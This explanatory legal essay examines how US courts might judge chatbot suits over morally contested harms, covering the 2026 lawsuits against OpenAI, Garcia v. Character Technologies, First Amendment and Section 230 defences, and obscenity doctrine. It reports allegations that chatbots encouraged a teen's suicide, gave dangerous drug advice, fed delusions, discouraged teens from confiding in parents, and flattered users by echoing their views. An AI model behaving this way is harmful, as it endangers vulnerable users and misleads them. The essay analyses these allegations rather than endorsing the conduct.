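# How courts could judge disputed moral harms from chatbots: obscenity tests, the reasonable person and expert evidence

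## What counts as a contested value harm, and what courts have been asked so far

A contested value harm is an alleged injury that counts as harm only on a moral view that a large part of the public rejects. The idea has become practical because of chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language on nearly any subject. By October 2026, nine American states and many private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI over what its chatbot, ChatGPT, told users. Those suits mostly concern deaths, delusions and children's data. But chatbots also discuss sex, God and politics with adults, and some of those adults or their families will come to believe that a conversation wronged them, while their neighbours may think it did no wrong or even some good.

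Courts have faced moral questions like this before. In obscenity cases, jurors decide what their community accepts, and in accident cases they decide what a reasonable person would have done. Both methods produce verdicts, but it is much less clear whether they are fair to people whose moral views are rejected.

### Three kinds of claim

One way to sort claims is to ask what the two sides would still dispute if they had a complete record of what happened, including every word of the conversation.

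When a teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him, both sides agree that his death was a harm but disagree about what caused it. The company may argue that he would have died anyway, or that he worked around the safeguards. Better evidence brings the two sides closer to an answer.

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for explicit role play, gets it, and a year later regards it as a degradation that the company sold him. A chatbot might also advise a woman with doubts about her religion to leave it, or give a voter who asks about taxes an answer that leans toward one party. The transcript can't settle these cases, because people agree on what the chatbot wrote and dispute whether the user was harmed. These are pure cases of contested value harm, and they run in every political direction. A chatbot that urges the doubting woman to stay in her church, or tells a gay man to pray for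 different desires, harms the user according to one common view and helps the user according to another.

Some claims will mix contested and uncontested harms. Suppose the woman leaves, her parents stop speaking to her, and she becomes depressed and loses her job as a result. Everyone accepts that depression and lost wages are harms, but the loss of her faith is a harm only to people who valued the faith. The break with her parents is even harder to judge, because a secular juror may blame the parents while a devout juror may blame the chatbot. Her lawyer has good reason to plead all of these together, because the lost wages help get the case to a jury, which then hears about the loss of faith too.

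A claim can still be a contested value harm when the distress is sincere. The man who regrets the role play may suffer badly, but it is still an open question whether the law should treat his suffering as the company's wrong. The phrase "a large part of the public" also has no exact threshold. A moral view is clearly contested if two in five people reject it, but not if only one in twenty do. Between those levels, someone would have to find out how opinion divides.

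### How a civil court divides the work

Most private suits against chatbot makers allege torts, which are civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The most familiar tort is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, rely more on consumer protection statutes, which let a state seek penalties and court orders on the public's behalf. Both kinds of case open with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations but is not evidence. At the first stage, the judge generally assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

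Judges decide questions of law, such as whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. The trier of fact, usually a jury, decides questions of fact, such as what the chatbot wrote and whether the user acted on it. Whether a company behaved "reasonably" or "outrageously" is partly a question of each kind. The judge states the test, and the jurors apply it, drawing on their own sense of right and wrong. Contested value harms mostly raise these mixed questions.

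In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Much of obscenity law developed in criminal cases, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The civil standard works well for factual questions but badly for moral ones. If 55 percent of a county thinks that advice to leave a church is harmful, that doesn't mean there is a 55 percent chance that the advice is harmful. A jury can weigh evidence about what the county thinks, but it is much less clear what it would mean to weigh evidence about whether the county is right.

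Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. People can know in advance what a rule requires, but rules prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some that is harmful. A standard can fit the case at hand, but whoever applies it must decide what it requires. When that decision is a moral judgment, the outcome may depend on who makes it.

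### The lawsuits as they stand

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, contains ten counts against OpenAI's companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four are brought under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two counts of strict liability (responsibility for an unsafe product without proof of carelessness), fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms the community. Florida wants a jury trial, damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the Act.

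Most of the alleged harms are severe. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after ChatGPT helped him plan it. A Florida State University student got information from ChatGPT about his handgun and the student union's busy hours before he killed two people and injured six. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT told him he could safely take Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. Allan Brooks, who never finished high school, spent weeks believing he had broken modern cryptography, and paid for a subscription to continue the work. Florida also alleges addiction among teenagers, a decline in users' critical thinking, bad tax advice and the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent.

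In late September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports that the state requested a temporary injunction, an order that binds a defendant while the case goes on.

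On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were not. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI says it has already built protections for children and will keep adding to them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and also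 mentions a September suit by the Canadian province of British Columbia.

Private suits are increasing faster. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) counted more than 20 pending against OpenAI in June and noted that Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, had settled. By October there were dozens. Many of those in California's state courts are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, in San Francisco, which puts separate suits that raise common questions before one judge. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, expects its latest cases to join the proceeding. In two of them, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. A proposed class action filed in federal court on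 October 13 concerns children's data.

### Whether any of these suits turns on disputed values

Very few of these allegations depend on a moral view that many people reject, so a devout Baptist and a committed atheist could sit on any of these juries without their differences mattering much. Bernard and Hendrix found that the examples of harm in the eight October complaints centre on physical injury and things that can lead to it, such as delusions and dangerous medical advice. Most of the other examples concern money, critical thinking, children's data and computer crimes by "rogue" agents (AI programs that act on their own).

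Florida's complaint comes nearest to a moral claim, at least in its wording. Under the test its lawyers quote from the state's supreme court, a business practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous" or does consumers substantial injury. Read literally, the "or" would let a plaintiff win on immorality without showing substantial injury, provided that the practice also offended public policy. The Florida Attorney General titles the first count "Unfair and Immoral Acts or Practices" and lists ten immoral acts, but these are almost word for word the ten acts that the same count lists as unfair, including missing warnings, missing age checks, thin safety testing, false claims of reliability and pretended emotion. The nuisance count refers to harm to "decency, or morals" and then returns to self-harm, violence and addiction.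 The moral vocabulary therefore adds no conduct to the case, though a future attorney general might use it in a complaint about blasphemous or explicit output.

Florida cites other material on contested values in the same document, though none of its counts depends on it. It cites a psychologist's warning that agreeable chatbots may damage young people's moral character, and a simulation study in which chatbots supported a teenager's wish to drop out of high school 40 percent of the time. A footnote quotes Pope Leo XIV on the ideological bias that AI systems take on from their designers.

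Age and consent explain a good deal of the agreement. In August 2025 a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). They probably would not all have signed the same letter about adults. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* covers a proposed class action by women whom Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, depicted in sexual situations. The women's grievance is that someone made false sexual images of them, and even a person who finds pornography acceptable can share it.

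The best candidate for a mixed claim is the suit over Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Nobody disputes that his death is a harm, but the idea that life is suffering has a long history in Buddhism and European philosophy, and teachers discuss it with teenagers. One of the family's lawyers objects to "discussions far beyond his age and maturity", which is a complaint about the subject as well as the outcome. A jury could find for the family because the chatbot let a boy drift toward suicide or because the jurors think pessimism is unfit for the young, and an ordinary verdict would not show which reason they relied on.

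Officials' threats have gone further than these complaints. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism had put Donald Trump last. He treated the ranking as possible consumer deception, although it is a political judgment on which Americans disagree. In the same month a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after the authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan and to religious values. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the October demands would restrict self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would eventually have to decide which people's values the models must match.

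Few suits allege purely moral harm, probably in part because lawyers who are paid only if they win would rather take a case over a teenager's death than one over a churchgoer's moral objection. Even if this guess is right, more moral suits may follow once the easier cases have established that companies can be made to pay damages.

### Five fairness questions

When such a claim reaches a court, the judge will need a test, and people on both sides of the moral question will have to accept it. Five questions help compare the possible tests.

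1. Does the test give notice, so that a company can tell beforehand which outputs would make it liable?
2. Does it treat moral groups equally, so that the woman told to leave her church and the woman told to stay have the same chance?
3. Does it decide like cases alike, or does the same conversation win in one courtroom and lose in the next?
4. Does it rest on checkable evidence, which the losing side can examine and attack?
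5. Does it protect minority views, including those that most jurors find repellent?

None of the five questions requires an opinion on whether leaving a religion is bad. People who disagree about that can each have reasons to want the answer to all five to be yes. An evangelical in San Francisco and an atheist in a small Southern town are both likely to face a jury of people unlike themselves, and either might sue over a chatbot's answer in one case and defend a chatbot's answer in another.

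This is a self-interested argument, and it is weaker for anyone who expects to be in the majority everywhere. The American philosopher John Rawls offered a moral one in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free societies produce lasting disagreement among people who are neither stupid nor selfish. The evidence on deep questions is complex, the concepts are vague, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their lives have taught them different things. He called these causes the burdens of judgment. Someone who recognises them should hesitate to use state power over others for reasons they could reasonably reject. Rawls was mainly concerned with constitutional essentials and basic justice, so applying the idea to a damages award stretches it. That seems fair enough, since a judgment for damages is also state power, and the loser must pay whether persuaded or not.

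The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about religion or the good life. If he is right, shifting the argument from morality to fairness doesn't end the disagreement. A believer who holds that losing one's faith is the worst thing that can happen may see no merit in a test that treats the two churchgoers alike, and may regard the fifth question as disguised liberalism. The objection has force, but less against the first, third and fourth questions than against the second and fifth, because even a zealot wants to know the law in advance and to see the evidence against him. Waldron's own remedy was a vote by an elected legislature, which would take the matter away from juries and make the churchgoer's claim depend on which side had won the last election.

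## Deciding whether a court may punish the output at all

An American court can't enforce a moral standard against speech that the First Amendment protects, no matter who sets the standard. A company sued over a chatbot's words will raise the amendment early, usually in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone gathers evidence. The judge has to ask whether the output is speech, whose speech it is, whether it belongs to one of the few unprotected categories, and whether the plaintiff is attacking the words or the design of the product. Plaintiffs with a moral grievance have the most trouble with the last two questions.

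### Why a private lawsuit counts as government action

The First Amendment restricts only the government, but it can also protect a defendant in a lawsuit between private parties. The Supreme Court applied it this way in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper over a civil rights advertisement that contained some errors, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Alabama's supreme court thought that the Constitution had no bearing on a private libel suit. The justices unanimously disagreed, because Alabama's courts had used a rule of state law to punish speech. It made no difference that judges had developed the rule or that a private citizen had invoked it.

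The justices also saw that damages can frighten speakers more than criminal penalties do. Sullivan's award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and the newspaper had none of the safeguards of a criminal trial, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A chatbot company has even more reason for fear, because any of its chatbot's millions of users might sue. If a few juries punish the company because its chatbot discussed a subject, it may block that subject for everyone. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), warns that litigants could force developers to remove any view the litigants dislike.

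*Sullivan* didn't abolish libel suits. It means that a judge has to test a damages claim against the First Amendment, and many claims pass.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a mother's wrongful death suit in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she had only the mother's allegations, and the account that follows comes from them.

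Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where both founders had worked. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities, fictional people and others. The characters stutter, appear to type, and often insist they are real. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were romantic and sexual. He also talked with a character described as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit the junior varsity basketball team. In his journal he wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days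 later he found it and asked the character what it would think if he came home right then. He got an encouraging reply and shot himself moments afterwards.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies' lawyer wrote, "The medium makes no difference," and that the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

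### Whether the output is speech, and whose

A First Amendment defense has to rest on someone's rights. A chatbot is not a person under the Bill of Rights, as Conway noted, and FIRE knows of no litigant who has argued otherwise. That leaves the company as a possible speaker and the users as listeners. Garcia's lawyers said that the company couldn't assert its users' rights. Conway ruled that it could, and compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert young men's rights in challenging a law against selling them beer. This part of the ruling would help a company in a dispute over values, since many other users may have welcomed the kind of conversation that the plaintiff regrets.

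But users have a First Amendment right to the output only if it is speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. This was partly because the defendants' briefs compared the chatbots to video game characters and social media, both of which the Supreme Court protects, without explaining how they are alike. The Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so the defendants had to show that a language model's words also express something. Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intent to express a message. Conway agreed with the defendants that this requirement comes from the test for conduct, such as burning a flag, but she thought that even pure speech has to be expressive.

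Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if engineers write an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out their choice to exclude a message. But she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners only tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to work out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language model's decisions than the engineers'.

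The ruling is narrower than many headlines about it. Conway declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, at a stage when no one had yet produced evidence about how the model worked. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway also couldn't consider what Google had done to fix the risks its employees raised in 2021. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Barrett, writing only for herself, had raised questions about removing other people's posts, which is different from composing new text.

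Critics thought Conway should have recognized chatbot output as speech at once. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls her answer unfortunate. FIRE argues that arranging words into an intelligible message is the plainest example of speech, whoever holds the right. In its view, developers express themselves when they train and tune a model to produce the answers they want, and users do so when they steer it. FIRE adds that courts protect the making of speech as well as the finished product, quoting Justice Antonin Scalia that once a government licenses printers, "it matters little whether authors are still free to write."

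The argument that developers are the speakers of a chatbot's output is weakest when they made few choices about what it would say. Nobody at Character Technologies, for example, decided that the Daenerys chatbot should ask a boy to come home. A company that writes detailed guidance on how its model should discuss abortion looks much more like the engineers Barrett described, and has a better claim to be the speaker.

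The argument from listeners' rights can apply even if no human wrote each sentence. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request in writing any communist propaganda mailed from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The decision rested on the recipients' rights, not the foreign senders'. If adults may read a hostile government's pamphlets, it is hard to see why they should lose all protection when they ask a chatbot about God. *Lamont* involved human authors, so it doesn't settle whether chatbot output is protected, but most judges will probably treat conversations about religion and politics as speech.

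No appeals court considered the question in Garcia's case. Character Technologies and Google asked for an immediate appeal, which federal law allows when a disputed legal question controls a case and an early answer could shorten it. FIRE supported them because first rulings on a new technology tend to last. The family replied that the speech questions were interesting but would do little to advance the case, according to *Family* (2025), in the legal news service Mealey's. Conway rejected four outside briefs as unhelpful, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). She then refused to allow the appeal because the case would go on even if the companies won it, and because the higher court would have to examine the factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*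 (2025).

All the defendants then settled. Duffy, reporting for CNN, dates the court filing to January 7, 2026, and says they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available.

### Whether the output belongs to an unprotected category

The state may punish some speech for its content. The main unprotected categories are obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, child pornography and speech that is part of a crime. Advice to leave a church and a politically slanted answer about taxes fit none of these categories. Explicit role play with an adult can lose protection if it is obscene, which depends partly on what the community accepts.

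A plaintiff might ask for a new category of unprotected speech, perhaps for intimate moral advice from machines, by arguing that such advice is worth little and does a lot of damage. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *United States v. Stevens* (2010). A jury had convicted Robert Stevens of selling dogfighting videos, under a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty. The government proposed that courts decide whether a category of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against the harm it does to society. Chief Justice John Roberts called the idea "startling and dangerous" and wrote that Americans had already done the weighing when they adopted the First Amendment. The unprotected categories come from a long tradition of restriction, and the government had shown no such tradition for depictions of cruelty. The law exempted works of serious value, but Roberts answered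 that most ordinary conversation has no serious value and the Constitution protects it anyway, a point that also applies to much of what people say to chatbots.

The Court applied the same reasoning to children a year later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, borrowing its wording from the law on sexual material. Scalia found no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and cited the Grimms' fairy tales. When Justice Samuel Alito described some of the games in detail, Scalia replied that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression".

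California could still have won by passing strict scrutiny, the test for most laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. It had to show a compelling interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it. California offered psychological studies, but they mostly showed correlation, and the effects were small and about the same as those of television cartoons. A plaintiff who says a chatbot corrupted an adult would have a harder time, because the two sides wouldn't agree on what a study should measure.

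*Stevens* and *Brown* protect minority views well. When people disagree morally about a text, they usually disagree about its worth and its harm, so a judge who weighed one against the other would be choosing a side. But relying on tradition is also biased, because it preserves the objections of past majorities. Earlier generations restricted sexual material and tolerated violence. Justice Stephen Breyer complained in his *Brown* dissent that a state could stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the player ties up, tortures and kills her. The exception for sexual material does not help people whose deepest moral objection is to cruelty or blasphemy, and they have no exception of their own.

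### Whether the claim attacks the words or the product

Because protected words are hard to punish, plaintiffs' lawyers prefer to argue that the product is defective. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, so they have dismissed product claims over violent games and films. But the app that delivers the words can still be a product. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited an earlier case in which a state judge let a man hit by a Lyft driver treat Lyft's app as a product. The man claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

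Conway allowed Garcia's product claims on the same basis, but only as far as they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained about the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports a related argument that the company could program the chatbot not to abuse children and didn't because it was desperate for users. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, on the state law grounds that Garcia alleged no offensive physical contact and that the conduct was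 aimed at Sewell, not her.

Some of the design defects alleged in Garcia are hard to separate from the chatbot's words. An age check works the same way whatever the chatbot says, but nobody can build a filter for indecent content without first deciding what is indecent. A character's stutter is also part of how it speaks, much like an actor's delivery.

One rough way to tell whether a complaint is about a chatbot's design or its message is to keep the design and reverse the message. If the woman whom a chatbot advised to leave her church objects to the advice, her complaint disappears once the chatbot tells her to stay. If she objects instead that the chatbot pretended to be human and agreed for months with whatever she was already inclined to think, a woman whom the same chatbot had persuaded to stay could make the same complaint. A rule against that behaviour would give both women the same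 chance of success, and a judge could more easily describe it as a rule about design.

Both women would still have to prove an injury. If the only injury is a lost faith, or a faith kept too long, the jury must again judge the message. Design claims are therefore much more useful in mixed cases, where the user also lost money or became ill.

The suit over the Florida State University shooting tests the same distinction in a case without moral disagreement. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Vandana Joshi is suing in federal court in Tallahassee over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Joshi says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate, according to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Orlando Weekly reports that her lawyers plead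 negligence, gross negligence and defective design, and argue that ChatGPT either failed to piece together the threat or was never designed to recognise it.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responds that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

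Joshi's theory suits this argument because failing to alert anyone would be a fault even if every answer ChatGPT gave was accurate and lawful to print. She would have more difficulty if she relied on the answers alone. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help murderers, whereas OpenAI says it didn't know.

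### The separate question of Section 230

Internet companies have a second defence in Section 230 of the Communications Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals court to interpret Section 230 read it as a broad immunity, and FIRE notes that hundreds of courts followed. Under that reading, a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote the post but not Facebook.

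A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is hard to say that someone else provided them. The statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that AI-generated text would fall outside the statute's protection, though the Court decided the case on other grounds. A company could reply that the model draws on other people's writing and follows the user's prompts. That argument has some force when a chatbot merely quotes a web page, but little when it gives a woman personal advice about her faith.

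Courts have had few occasions to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. Conway's order doesn't mention the statute. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for the company in a suit over a false statement by ChatGPT, relying on ordinary defamation law.

Using one of these defences can also weaken the other. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat a platform's recommendations as its own expression, and concluded that Section 230 therefore didn't cover them. A chatbot company that claims First Amendment protection for its model's answers as its own speech risks the same conclusion. It can try to avoid this by asserting its users' right to listen, as Conway has already allowed one company to do.

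### How moral objections strengthen the defence

Most of the October state suits against OpenAI are fairly safe from a First Amendment defence, because the amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. The defence gets stronger the more the plaintiff relies on disapproval of what the chatbot wrote. The Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that a general law gets demanding scrutiny when a message triggers it, so negligence law can face that scrutiny even though it applies to careless drivers as well as chatbots. The Court has also thrown out damages for distress caused by a cruel parody in *Hustler v. Falwell* and by a hateful funeral protest in *Snyder v. Phelps*. Punishing a chatbot for advising a woman to leave her church, but not for advising her to stay, is viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow. Missouri's complaint that chatbots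 ranked Donald Trump last on antisemitism has the same problem.

This protection helps people on both sides of American politics. Character Technologies relied on two decisions from the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *Wollschlaeger v. Governor of Florida* (2017), the court struck down a conservative legislature's limits on doctors asking patients about guns. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), it struck down liberal local governments' bans on counselling meant to change a minor's sexual orientation.

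If a plaintiff has a sincere moral grievance, her lawyer will probably advise her to leave it out of the complaint and focus on age checks, false advertising and lost wages. The man who regrets his explicit role play has one more option, because sexual material is the only material in these examples that a court may punish for offending the community.

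## The obscenity test and how it divides a moral question

An American jury may decide partly by local opinion whether the law protects a sexual text that offends some adults and pleases others. Obscenity law divides the moral question into parts, and local opinion controls some of them but not whether the work has serious value. Judges took more than a century to arrive at that division, and some of the tests they abandoned would appeal to anyone who wants to hold chatbot companies liable.

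### From the most susceptible reader to the average person

Early censors in England and its American colonies worried more about religion than about sex. Gray (1987) recounts in *Balancing Community Standards against Constitutional Freedoms of Speech and Press* that the Catholic Church accepted Boccaccio's *Decameron* after its sinning priests and nuns were rewritten as laypeople. In 1708 an English court dismissed a charge over a bawdy book because the book did no harm to religion. English judges recognised obscenity as a separate crime only in 1727.

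The first influential definition of obscenity came from *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868). Henry Scott had sold an anti-Catholic pamphlet about the questions priests asked women in confession. Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn asked whether the text tended "to deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to such influences and who might get hold of it. He held that Scott's religious motive was no defence.

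American courts adopted Cockburn's test after Congress passed the Comstock Act of 1873, which banned obscene material from the mail. As Gray explains, a jury could convict based on selected passages and their likely effect on especially susceptible people, such as the immature or the mentally weak. Anthony Comstock, the campaigner behind the Act, enforced it as an agent of the Post Office. He claimed to have secured more than 3,600 convictions and destroyed 160 tons of literature.

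The *Hicklin* test judges material by its effect on the most vulnerable reader. Under this test, a company couldn't offer a chatbot's explicit role play to anyone if one unstable adult might react badly to it. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected a similar law, which banned books that might harm the young, because it left adults with only what was fit for children.

Later that year, in *Roth v. United States*, Justice William Brennan wrote for the Court that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but he also narrowed its definition. Jurors now had to decide whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.

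For the next 16 years the justices could not agree on the details. Justice Potter Stewart wrote of hard-core pornography in 1964, "I know it when I see it." Two years later, in a case about the eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill*, three justices added that obscene material had to be "utterly without redeeming social value", which is nearly impossible to prove. From 1967 the Court often reversed convictions without explanation when five justices, each using his own test, thought the material was protected.

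### Miller's three questions

Marvin Miller advertised adult books by mass mailing, and one of his unrequested brochures reached an elderly woman (Adams, 2012, *An Objective Approach to Obscenity in the Digital Age*). His appeal led to *Miller v. California* (1973), in which five U.S. Supreme Court justices finally agreed on a test for obscenity. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion sets out three questions, and a work is obscene only if the answer to all three is yes.

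1. Would the average person, applying contemporary community standards, find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest?
2. Does the work depict or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines?
3. Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

Jurors decide whether a work appeals to prurient interest by their community's standards rather than their own. In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), the Court held that material that arouses only normal, healthy desire isn't prurient. Jurors therefore have to separate healthy desire from shameful desire, and a conservative Catholic and a gay atheist may draw that line in very different places.

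Legislators and jurors each decide part of the question of whether a work is patently offensive. State law must specify the kinds of sexual conduct in advance, either in the statute or in the state courts' reading of it. Burger's examples included sexual acts, masturbation and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". Jurors then decide whether the work shows that conduct in a way that goes clearly beyond what the community accepts. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court let them draw on their own knowledge of local views.

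Jurors also consider whether a work has serious value. Burger made convictions easier on this point, because a prosecutor no longer had to prove that a work was worthless in every respect, as Teaching American History's *Miller v. California* explains. But he didn't say clearly whose opinion of the work's value should count.

### Why a local majority can't vote a work's value away

In July 1983, detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from Richard Pope and Charles Morrison, shop assistants at different adult bookstores. At each man's trial, the prosecution called only two police officers, according to Gray. Each man called a student who had bought similar magazines around the state and a pollster who had surveyed how far Illinois adults accepted explicit material. The judges told the jurors to assess both the value and the offensiveness of the magazines by how ordinary adults in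 the whole state would view them, and both juries convicted.

In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the instruction on value was wrong. Justice Byron White accepted that prurient interest and patent offensiveness depend on community standards. But he reasoned that a work's ideas don't need a majority's approval to deserve protection, and that its value doesn't vary from one community to another. The jurors should have asked whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the magazines. White added in a footnote that a reasonable person might find value in a work even if only a minority of the population did.

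The division makes sense because the questions have different purposes. A community's standards are a fact about its members, so their opinions are the natural evidence. The question about value exists to protect works that those people dislike. If the same majority answered both questions, a town that found a novel disgusting would usually also find it worthless, and the novel's admirers would have no separate defence.

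White sent the two men's cases back so that the Illinois court could decide whether the mistake had mattered. The convictions could stand if no rational juror, properly instructed, could have found value in the magazines. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted the new standard but, as Oyez notes, objected to letting the convictions stand on this basis.

Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in his dissent that reasonable people often disagree about whether a sexual work has serious value, and that White's standard gives jurors no way to decide such a case. He expected many jurors to assume that the majority who saw no value in a book were more reasonable than the minority who did, which would bring local opinion back into the test as a measure of reasonableness. Stevens would have protected a work sold to consenting adults if *some* reasonable people could find serious value in it.

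Stevens's version suits disputed moral harms better. Suppose a third of thoughtful readers see real literary merit in an explicit story a chatbot wrote, and the rest see none. Under White's standard, the jurors have to decide which group the reasonable person belongs to. Under Stevens's standard, the story is protected because some thoughtful readers see merit in it. The drawback is that very little would ever be obscene, since almost every work has a sensible defender somewhere, but Stevens was content with that.

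Justice Antonin Scalia joined White's opinion because he thought it followed *Miller* faithfully, but he doubted that anyone could judge art objectively. He thought litigating about taste was as useless as arguing about it, and he wanted the Court to reconsider *Miller*. Brennan, in dissent, repeated his earlier view that nobody can define obscenity clearly enough to punish people for it.

### Who belongs to the average person

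Jurors who judge material by a community's average standard need to know whom the community includes. A jury convicted William Pinkus on 11 counts for mailing sexual brochures, a magazine and a film to adults, after the trial judge told jurors that the community included children and sensitive people. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the instruction included children. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that a conscientious juror who counted children would arrive at a much lower average, and so hold material for adults to a standard meant for the young.

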